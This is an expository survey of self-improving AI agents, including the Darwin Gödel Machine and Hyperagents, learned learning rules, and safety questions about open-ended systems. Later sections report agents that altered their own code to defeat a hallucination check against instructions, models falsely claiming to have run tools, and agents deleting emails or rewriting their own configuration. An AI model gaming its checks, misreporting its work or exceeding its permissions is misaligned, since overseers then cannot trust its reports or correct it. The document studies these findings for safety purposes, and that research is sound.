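The machine will have to ignore some useful changes because its axioms can't prove that they are useful. Its axioms, like any consistent axioms that a computer can check, leave some questions about programs unsettled. Schmidhuber accepts this and replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists.

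Time is a more practical obstacle. The initial searcher tries every possible proof-finding program and gives each a share of the running time, with larger shares for shorter programs. If a program *w* has a share *P*(*w*) and would find a proof in *f* steps, the whole search takes roughly *f*/*P*(*w*) steps. A program 100 bits long might have a share of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if it needed only one step, the search would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40,000 years on a computer that does a billion billion steps per second. The machine could switch to a faster searcher, but the old searcher would first have to find a proof that the new one was better.

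The axioms are also hard to supply. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a programming agent that receives a new tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the language model inside the agent, depending on how the model was trained. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove which will happen, but researchers can find out by testing the agent with the tool.

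### Testing in place of proof

The Darwin Gödel Machine does just that. It starts with one programming agent, which consists of Python code around a language model and can run commands and edit files. The system then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few working children are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. Examine the parent's record on earlier tasks and write a request for one new feature.
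3. Let the parent add the feature to its own code, which creates a child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
5. Store the child if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python software, the best agent's success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which has smaller tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark figures are more reliable, because the best of 80 agents on a small set of tasks has probably also been lucky on them.

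The language model's weights never changed, so the gains came from better use of the same model. The first agent could view or replace only whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. They could also attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. These are all sensible engineering changes that programmers would recognise.

Two agents in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. When the researchers removed the archive, so that each agent had to build on the latest one, a bad edit made later progress harder. In another test, they kept the archive but had the original agent do all the editing, and scores rose early but soon levelled off. Both reduced versions ended with lower scores than the full system on both benchmarks.

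The improved code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had never used, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%. An agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself.

Step 2 limits how far the system can rewrite itself. The researchers wrote the instructions for this step by hand. Following them, a language model reads the agent's code, a record of a task and the test results, then suggests one general improvement to the agent's programming. The agent can carry out the suggestion, but it can't edit the instructions or change how the system chooses parents or scores children.

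The design depends on the benchmark testing a skill that self-improvement requires. An agent improves itself by editing its own code, so one that scores higher at programming should also be better at improving itself. A higher score on a poetry benchmark would be little evidence of an agent's ability to edit code.

### Making the improver editable

In the version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) remove the handwritten step. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts. The *task agent* does the work the system is scored on, and the *meta agent* edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent receives the location of the code and of earlier results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to "Modify any part of the codebase", but it has to work out what needs improving.

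The rest of the loop is similar to the Darwin machine's. If an agent has score *α* and *n* working children, its weight in the choice of parents is

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − *m*))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *m* is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. Suppose the top three scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. An agent with a score of 0.6 and four children has a weight of about 0.15, while one with a score of 0.4 and no children has a weight of about 0.27. The weaker agent is almost twice as likely to become a parent because the system has hardly tried it.

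Hyperagents did about as well on Polyglot as the Darwin machine, without the handwritten instructions that fit the machine to the task. Their median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The more important tests were outside programming. In one, the task agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the code that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing one that would get the robot's body as high as possible.

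The table gives median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations, along with the starting scores and the scores of existing solutions designed by people.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent doing all the editing | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
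| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The paper review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but most of that rise could have come from giving readable answers with very little judgement. The initial agent scored 0.0 because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the evaluator couldn't read them. During one run, an agent that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. The gain in judgement was therefore closer to the difference between 0.49 and 0.71, which is still substantial.

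The same problem affects the ablations. Guessing would have scored about half, so a median of 0.0 almost certainly means that most of those runs never fixed the format. The robot task gives a better comparison, because its initial agent sometimes produced a usable reward. Letting the meta agent change raised the median on that task from 0.213 to 0.372, a statistically significant difference. The lead over the version adapted by hand wasn't significant in either task. Hyperagents seem to have matched, without human help, what a person could achieve by rewriting the instructions.

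The robots also behaved differently. The hyperagents' rewards almost always led to jumping, while those from the hand-adapted version often led to standing. The existing reward depends only on height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. To jump, it first has to crouch, which lowers its body and therefore its reward. This makes the reward deceptive in the same way as the score for pulling one's fingers out of a finger trap.

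### Did it get better at improving?

The hyperagents also built tools for their own use. One wrote a program to track scores across generations, and another kept notes on what had worked. According to its notes, generation 55 got 63% of paper reviews right but rejected too many papers. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen to 52%. The agent recorded that an earlier change had gone too far, then wrote stricter criteria that rejected borderline papers by default.

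Useful notes don't prove that an agent has become a better improver, so Zhang and colleagues measured this directly. They froze a meta agent, gave it a task agent to work on and let it make new versions for 50 iterations. Its result, which they call imp@50, was

imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The task, which the hyperagents had never seen, was to grade solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Graders had to give each solution one of four marks and match the human experts' marks as often as possible.

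The researchers chose one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, based on how much its descendants improved rather than on its own score. They weighted a child's improvement at 60%, a grandchild's at 36%, and so on. They then tried moving the two parts of each hyperagent separately.

| Part moved from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
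| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

With both parts, the best new grader reached 0.630, compared with 0.0 for runs that began with the original agent. Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, and all five runs with only the meta agent scored at least 0.55. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin machine gained nothing when the researchers moved them to the new task.

This is good evidence that the system had improved its own ability to improve, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* says no deployed system has convincingly done. The starting score was again zero because of a formatting failure, so part of the gain must have come from fixing the format. But the original meta agent usually failed to fix it in 50 iterations. Noticing unreadable answers is a modest skill, but it does make a meta agent better at editing.

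The benefit was much less clear in a longer test. When the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 after 200 iterations, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the system a head start, but these runs can't show whether it raised the level the system would eventually reach.

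Starting with a strong task agent helped a little more. The researchers gave a transferred meta agent an existing human-designed grader and let the agent work for 200 iterations. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new grader gave more intermediate marks where the old one had tended to mark solutions entirely right or wrong.

### What the hyperagents couldn't change

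A hyperagent can rewrite its prompts, tools, memory and the way it makes changes. It can't alter the language model, the tasks, the evaluator or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it couldn't alter how parents were chosen either.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues did let the system edit how it chose parents. It began by choosing at random, and in every run it soon devised a version of a standard method that adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 when the system could edit the method, and 0.532 with the researchers' own formula. With five runs of each, none of these differences was significant, so it isn't clear that giving the system more control helped.

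*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes hyperagents and similar systems as "fully open-ended", but Zhang and colleagues write that their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. This is plausible, because an agent that has learned most of what it can from 100 training papers has little to gain from changing again. The fixed language model could also be the limit, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

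### Who improves the improver?

If one program improves another, the first program's design limits what it can do. Designers could add a third program to improve the first, but then nothing improves the third. However many levels they add, the top one stays fixed. This problem is the regress of meta-levels.

A self-referential program avoids the regress because it can edit the part of itself that does the editing, so it needs no separate top level. In Schmidhuber's design, a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. He therefore describes the possible meta-levels as "collapsed into one".

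Hyperagents achieve this only in part. The meta agent can edit itself, so there is no fixed editor above it. But a test score measures only how well the task agent does now. If an edit makes the meta agent much better at programming but leaves the task agent unchanged, the child will score the same as its parent. The edit will help only if the system happens to choose that child and its descendants score well. A proof in a Gödel machine would have counted those future benefits immediately.

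Like any self-rewriting program, a hyperagent has parts it cannot change, including its hardware and its objective. Zhang and colleagues see their contribution as letting the program change more of itself. Self-reference removes the need for an endless series of programs that edit one another, but which versions survive still depends on the program's environment. Biological evolution also depends on an environment, but one that keeps changing, unlike a fixed list of 100 papers.

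### Judging agents by their descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin machine, tries to account for future improvements by scoring a possible parent on the combined results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved only 10 of 40. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its descendants solved 26 of 40. The Darwin machine would tend to pick A, other things being equal, but the Huxley machine would usually pick B, because B and its descendants solved 30 of 50 tasks, compared with 16 of 50 for A and its descendants.

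*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the measure's true value for every family could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate those values from a few tests, and an agent with no descendants yet provides no data on how its descendants would perform.

According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley machine reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. This score isn't directly comparable to the Darwin machine's 50.0%, because the two machines used different language models.

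Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their system keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence when it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt. The Mendel machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two tasks, which helps to distinguish a general weakness from a chance failure. Or it can show two unrelated agents' attempts at the same task, so one can learn from what the other did right.

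Both systems used the same language model, and each made 24 edits and ran 200 tests. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the starting agent scored 51%, the Huxley machine's best agent 78% and the Mendel machine's 93%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores were 68%, 73% and 78%. The two machines' SWE-bench scores differ by only three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeated runs.

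The Polyglot agents were also tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that neither had practised on. The starting agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. The Huxley agent's gains were evidently at least partly specific to Polyglot. The Mendel agent's gains were more general, but its Polyglot score is now close to the maximum, so more rounds on that benchmark could hardly show further improvement.

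Other successors change different parts of the process. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools during a task instead of between rounds. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) explains that the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer together with the programming agent. The reviewer assesses each piece of work early, so part of the judging can change too. The full Polyglot tests still come afterward and stay fixed.

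### Learning rules found by machine

None of these systems change the language model's weights. Separate research in reinforcement learning has automated the design of the rule that changes a network's weights. Researchers normally write such rules as equations, after a lot of trial and error. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule found by a machine, called DiscoRL.

Their rule is itself a neural network, the *meta-network*. It starts with random weights, so its first updates are useless. A large population of agents then plays in different environments, and the same meta-network determines how each agent is updated. The researchers estimate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, make a change that should help, and repeat. Over time the agents learn faster because the rule improves.

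The agents also make predictions that have no meaning assigned in advance. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer might tell an agent to predict its future reward. Here, the meta-network can give the predictions whatever meaning turns out to be useful. Some came to signal large upcoming rewards, and others came to signal how uncertain the agent would be about its next actions.

Oh and colleagues found their first rule using 57 Atari games. It also worked well on two sets of environments that the search had not used. They then added those environments to the search and found a second rule, which they tested on Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best rules designed by people on several benchmarks, and its results improved as the search used more, and more varied, environments.

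In a comment in Nature, Lehman (2025) notes that until then, mainly human programmers had designed learning algorithms. DiscoRL shows that a machine can do some of this work at least as well. The regress remains, however, because people designed the procedure that improves the meta-network, and the meta-network can't edit it. Once the search is over, the rule stays fixed while it trains new agents.

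### When the model itself changes

Language-model agents would lose one of their main limits if they could also retrain their own models. Such an agent could change its weights (Θ in the notation of Zhou and colleagues) as well as the surrounding code (H) and the improvement procedure (Φ). The Darwin machine's builders hoped that agents would one day rewrite their own training code, but left this for later because training a large model takes so much computing power.

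The companies that train such models have the computing power, and they already use AI to help build its successors. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by about 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, so it had slightly sped up the training of models that could later power it. Since then, laboratories have handed over much more of their programming to AI.

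This loop runs much more slowly than loops that edit only code. The Darwin machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks to make 80 agents, or roughly four hours for each, while training a leading language model takes weeks or months. A laboratory can try ideas on small models first, but must then test whether they also work on large ones.

The parts of the process that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can go. Suppose half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for training runs. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. If people's decisions took up a tenth of the time and everything else became instant, it would go ten times as fast. The amount of code that AI writes can therefore increase much more than the pace of research. AI can also shorten the waiting by making training more efficient, as AlphaEvolve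 did.

In the published systems, people's remaining role is mainly to choose the goals and tests. They picked DiscoRL's environments, the hyperagents' tasks and the benchmarks for the Darwin machine and its successors. They also have to check that a higher score means a better system, since agents can learn to game their tests. If a change to an agent's code fails, an engineer can restore the previous version and try again a few hours later, but a mistake in training a large model may not show up until after months of expensive work.

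## Can people steer and understand an open-ended system?

An engineer can undo a bad change only after noticing it, and noticing is harder when nobody knew what to expect. Designers want an open-ended system to produce things they didn't foresee, so they can't list in advance everything it should avoid. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this a tension between creativity and control.

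They compare two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The first society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include better weapons. The second is so restrictive that it may never develop the technology.

The designer of an open-ended system can only indirectly influence what the system makes. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. Biological evolution, imagined as a project to create beneficial intelligence, shows how these can differ. It rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced people, who invented birth control to avoid reproducing.

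Ecoffet and colleagues don't think this last gap is entirely bad. They argue that justice, creativity and much else of value exist because people pursue more than reproduction. An AI agent might likewise end up with better aims than the ones its designers rewarded. But this is weak reassurance, because we judge evolution's results by values that evolution helped give us.

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. One likely reason is that the breeders chose the parents in every generation, while nobody could direct the toads after their release.

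### What could go wrong

Hughes and colleagues describe five areas of risk, and *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven risks that partly overlap with them. Several of the examples involve OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's files and accounts.

| Risk | Raised by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions that nobody predicted | Both | An OpenClaw agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting a user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. |
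| Behaviour that drifts | Sheth and colleagues | An OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. It took two weeks for anyone to notice the change in its behaviour. |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | Sheth and colleagues | Picbreeder users bred a picture of a skull, and 20 later evolutionary runs failed to breed it again. |
| Wasted resources | Sheth and colleagues | FunSearch took about a million iterations to find a useful rule for packing items into bins. |
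| Growth that outpaces safety work | Sheth and colleagues | OpenClaw's public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. |
| Chain reactions | Hughes and colleagues | In a "flash crash", automated trading can send share prices plunging within minutes. |

The OpenClaw agents weren't open-ended systems, and Sheth and colleagues present them only as early signs. The deleted emails are an especially weak example, since any agent that works for a long time can lose an instruction when its memory fills up. The agent that edited its own configuration is closer to the systems that rewrite themselves.

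Sheth and colleagues also try to show why a safety test soon goes out of date. Let *h*(*A*) be the harm that artifact *A* would do, and *M*ₜ what an observer has learned by time *t*. The observer's estimate of the risk is then

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ]

An artifact passes a safety test if its harm is no more than some limit ε. One artifact can pass while a later one exceeds the limit, but this could happen with any system whose products change. Open-endedness guarantees that later artifacts will be harder to predict, not that they will be more harmful. Nobody could predict AlphaGo's best moves, for example, but all of them were legal moves in a board game. It may therefore be easier to limit what a system can do than to predict what it will make.

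Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They don't prove this, and it seems too strong. A quicker safety test could make a system both faster and safer without making its output less novel.

### A perfect score without the work

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites a programming agent and tests the results, one self-editing agent earned a perfect score without doing what its designers wanted. The language model inside the agents sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and even described the output, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave the system 150 iterations to fix this, and used an automatic check to score each agent from 0 to 2.

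One agent scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it still had the fault. It had changed its own code so that the check no longer detected the fault, despite an instruction to leave the relevant part alone. Another agent had reduced the problem itself but scored 1.67, so selecting by score alone would have favored the wrong agent.

The agents did this even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from them. Hiding the code evidently helps, since the researchers report that this kind of gaming was more frequent when they didn't. The experiment tested each agent on just three tasks, which is too few to show much about how often such gaming happens.

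### Steering with written values

A score ranks results but doesn't specify how to achieve them. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (November 2026), Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen tested whether a short statement of values could guide the choices that a score leaves open.

In each run, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. It kept its code and notes between sessions but no other memory. At the start of every session it read the same list of values, which the researchers' software restored if the agent had altered it. Four lists came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values, which treats openness to change and conservation as opposites, and likewise self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The openness list, for instance, included the instruction to "prefer the bold transformation" to a safe tweak.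 For comparison, some agents received no list, and others read irrelevant text of about the same length.

There were six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing the number game 2048, with ten runs for each combination of task and list. Liang and colleagues scored the finished programs on tests the agents hadn't seen. They compared each list with having no values, using

δ = P(higher score than without values) − P(lower score than without values)

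| What the agent read | δ over all six tasks | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +0.38 | < 0.001 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 0.653 |
| Irrelevant text | −0.06 | 0.355 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 0.043 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 0.003 |

If we ignore ties, a δ of 0.38 means that the openness runs won about 69% of the comparisons.

The values also changed what the agents built. In one task, the program had to draw a polygon that met certain constraints. Every agent with the conservation list kept a search based on columns, while every agent with the openness list switched to one of two other methods. All ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs. But openness also led to longer and more complicated programs. On the two tasks where language models reviewed the code, they rated the openness programs less maintainable on average than the conservation programs. The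 values that raised the scores may therefore have made the programs harder for people to understand.

Values mattered more when the agent had more freedom. In the game 2048, average scores under different lists of values spread over 1.81 standard deviations when agents could rewrite the whole program, but only 0.70 when the main search engine was fixed. On the polygon task, Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own values. The differences between lists then shrank to about a third of their size, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. Most of the revised lists grew to several times their original length and filled up with advice about the task.

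This is good evidence that a few lines of text can influence how a capable agent works, but the effect may not be reliable. The advantage of openness over conservation disappeared with Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, and in the game 2048 even the irrelevant text lowered scores significantly. The lists also dealt mainly with how to choose the next change to a program. Nobody tested whether written values would stop an agent from gaming its score, and Liang and colleagues warn that a higher score doesn't show that an agent is safe.

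### Who may change the test?

An agent that could edit its own evaluator could lower the standard, and one that could edit the rule for choosing parents might favour its own descendants. Zhang and colleagues therefore prevented agents from editing either one in the main experiments of *Hyperagents*. They also ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general internet access and recorded every change.

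They acknowledge that this makes their experiments safer and more stable but limits how much the system can change. A fixed test also measures only what its designers thought of. In the self-play system J-Zero, the version with a fixed judge stopped improving, while the version whose judge kept learning continued to improve.

Zhang and colleagues see letting a system edit its own selection and evaluation as a promising next step. The practical case for editing selection is weak so far, since hyperagents that rewrote the rule for choosing parents did no better than the researchers' own rule. The Darwin machine's builders suggest keeping one part of a system unmodifiable so it can evaluate the rest and halt it if necessary. Sheth and colleagues prefer overseers that evolve with the system, because fixed checks go out of date, but someone would then have to check those overseers.

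A compromise would be to let the system change the tests it practises on but not the ones that decide whether people use the result. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does something similar by letting its reviewer evolve while keeping the final tests fixed. People would still have to update the final tests as the system found new ways to pass them. They would also have to keep up with the system's changes, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them.

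### When people can't follow

Understanding matters for open-endedness as well as safety. If a system's artifacts become too complex for people to learn from, they fail the learnability condition, and the system is no longer open-ended for those people, even if it still produces new things. This hasn't always happened with superhuman systems. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that people can improve their results against AlphaGo by studying how it plays.

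Mathematics in 2026 is a harder case. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration on September 11 against AI companies' use of open problems as a benchmark. In *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes their view that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight". A famous problem was a useful marker of progress because whoever solved it had usually found a new method.

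According to *25 Fields Medallists Issue a Joint Warning* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the medallists accept that AI can solve important problems. They object that companies announce some solutions too hastily for anyone to write them up properly, identify the new ideas and credit earlier work. They add that even a correct and original idea from an AI won't become an active part of mathematics unless mathematicians develop it and connect it to the rest of the subject.

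More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces, and that this may not be a bad thing.

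Nguyen is right that a community can understand more than any of its members. But people wrote the classification over decades, and each part had an author who could explain it. OpenAI released its results on 372 problems in a single day. If one mathematician needed a week to absorb each result, working through them all would take about seven years. A community could do it much faster, but only if enough people wanted to, and the next batch might arrive before they finished.

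Proof checkers such as Lean can establish that a proof is correct even if nobody has understood it, so people can trust a result without learning anything they could use elsewhere. But people can learn from at least some AI mathematics, since mathematicians have already built on the AI disproof of Erdős's distance conjecture.

### Explanation, selection and pace

One remedy is to require people to explain their work. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, every submission needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors may use AI, so someone could rehearse a model's explanation, though answering unexpected questions would be harder. The rule is too new for anyone to know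 whether it improves understanding.

Hughes and colleagues would build explanation into the system, by using AI to interpret the system's output or by designing the system to teach people. Programs are easier to explain than neural networks because people can read the code. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if a search invented new kinds of network, understanding even moderately complex ones could take enormous effort.

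Human selection has a better record. Ecoffet and colleagues cite experiments in which people's choices made novelty search more efficient, but those experiments didn't test whether the choices made it safer. People are also slow and expensive. A model trained on their preferences could make most of the choices, but the search might find results that the model rates highly and people wouldn't want.

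The remaining option is to slow down. Sheth and colleagues propose a "complexity budget", a limit on how much each artifact may differ from the last. They report no experiment showing how strict the limit would have to be, and many small steps could still add up to something nobody understands. STOC instead limits people, allowing each author at most five submissions. Its public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received.
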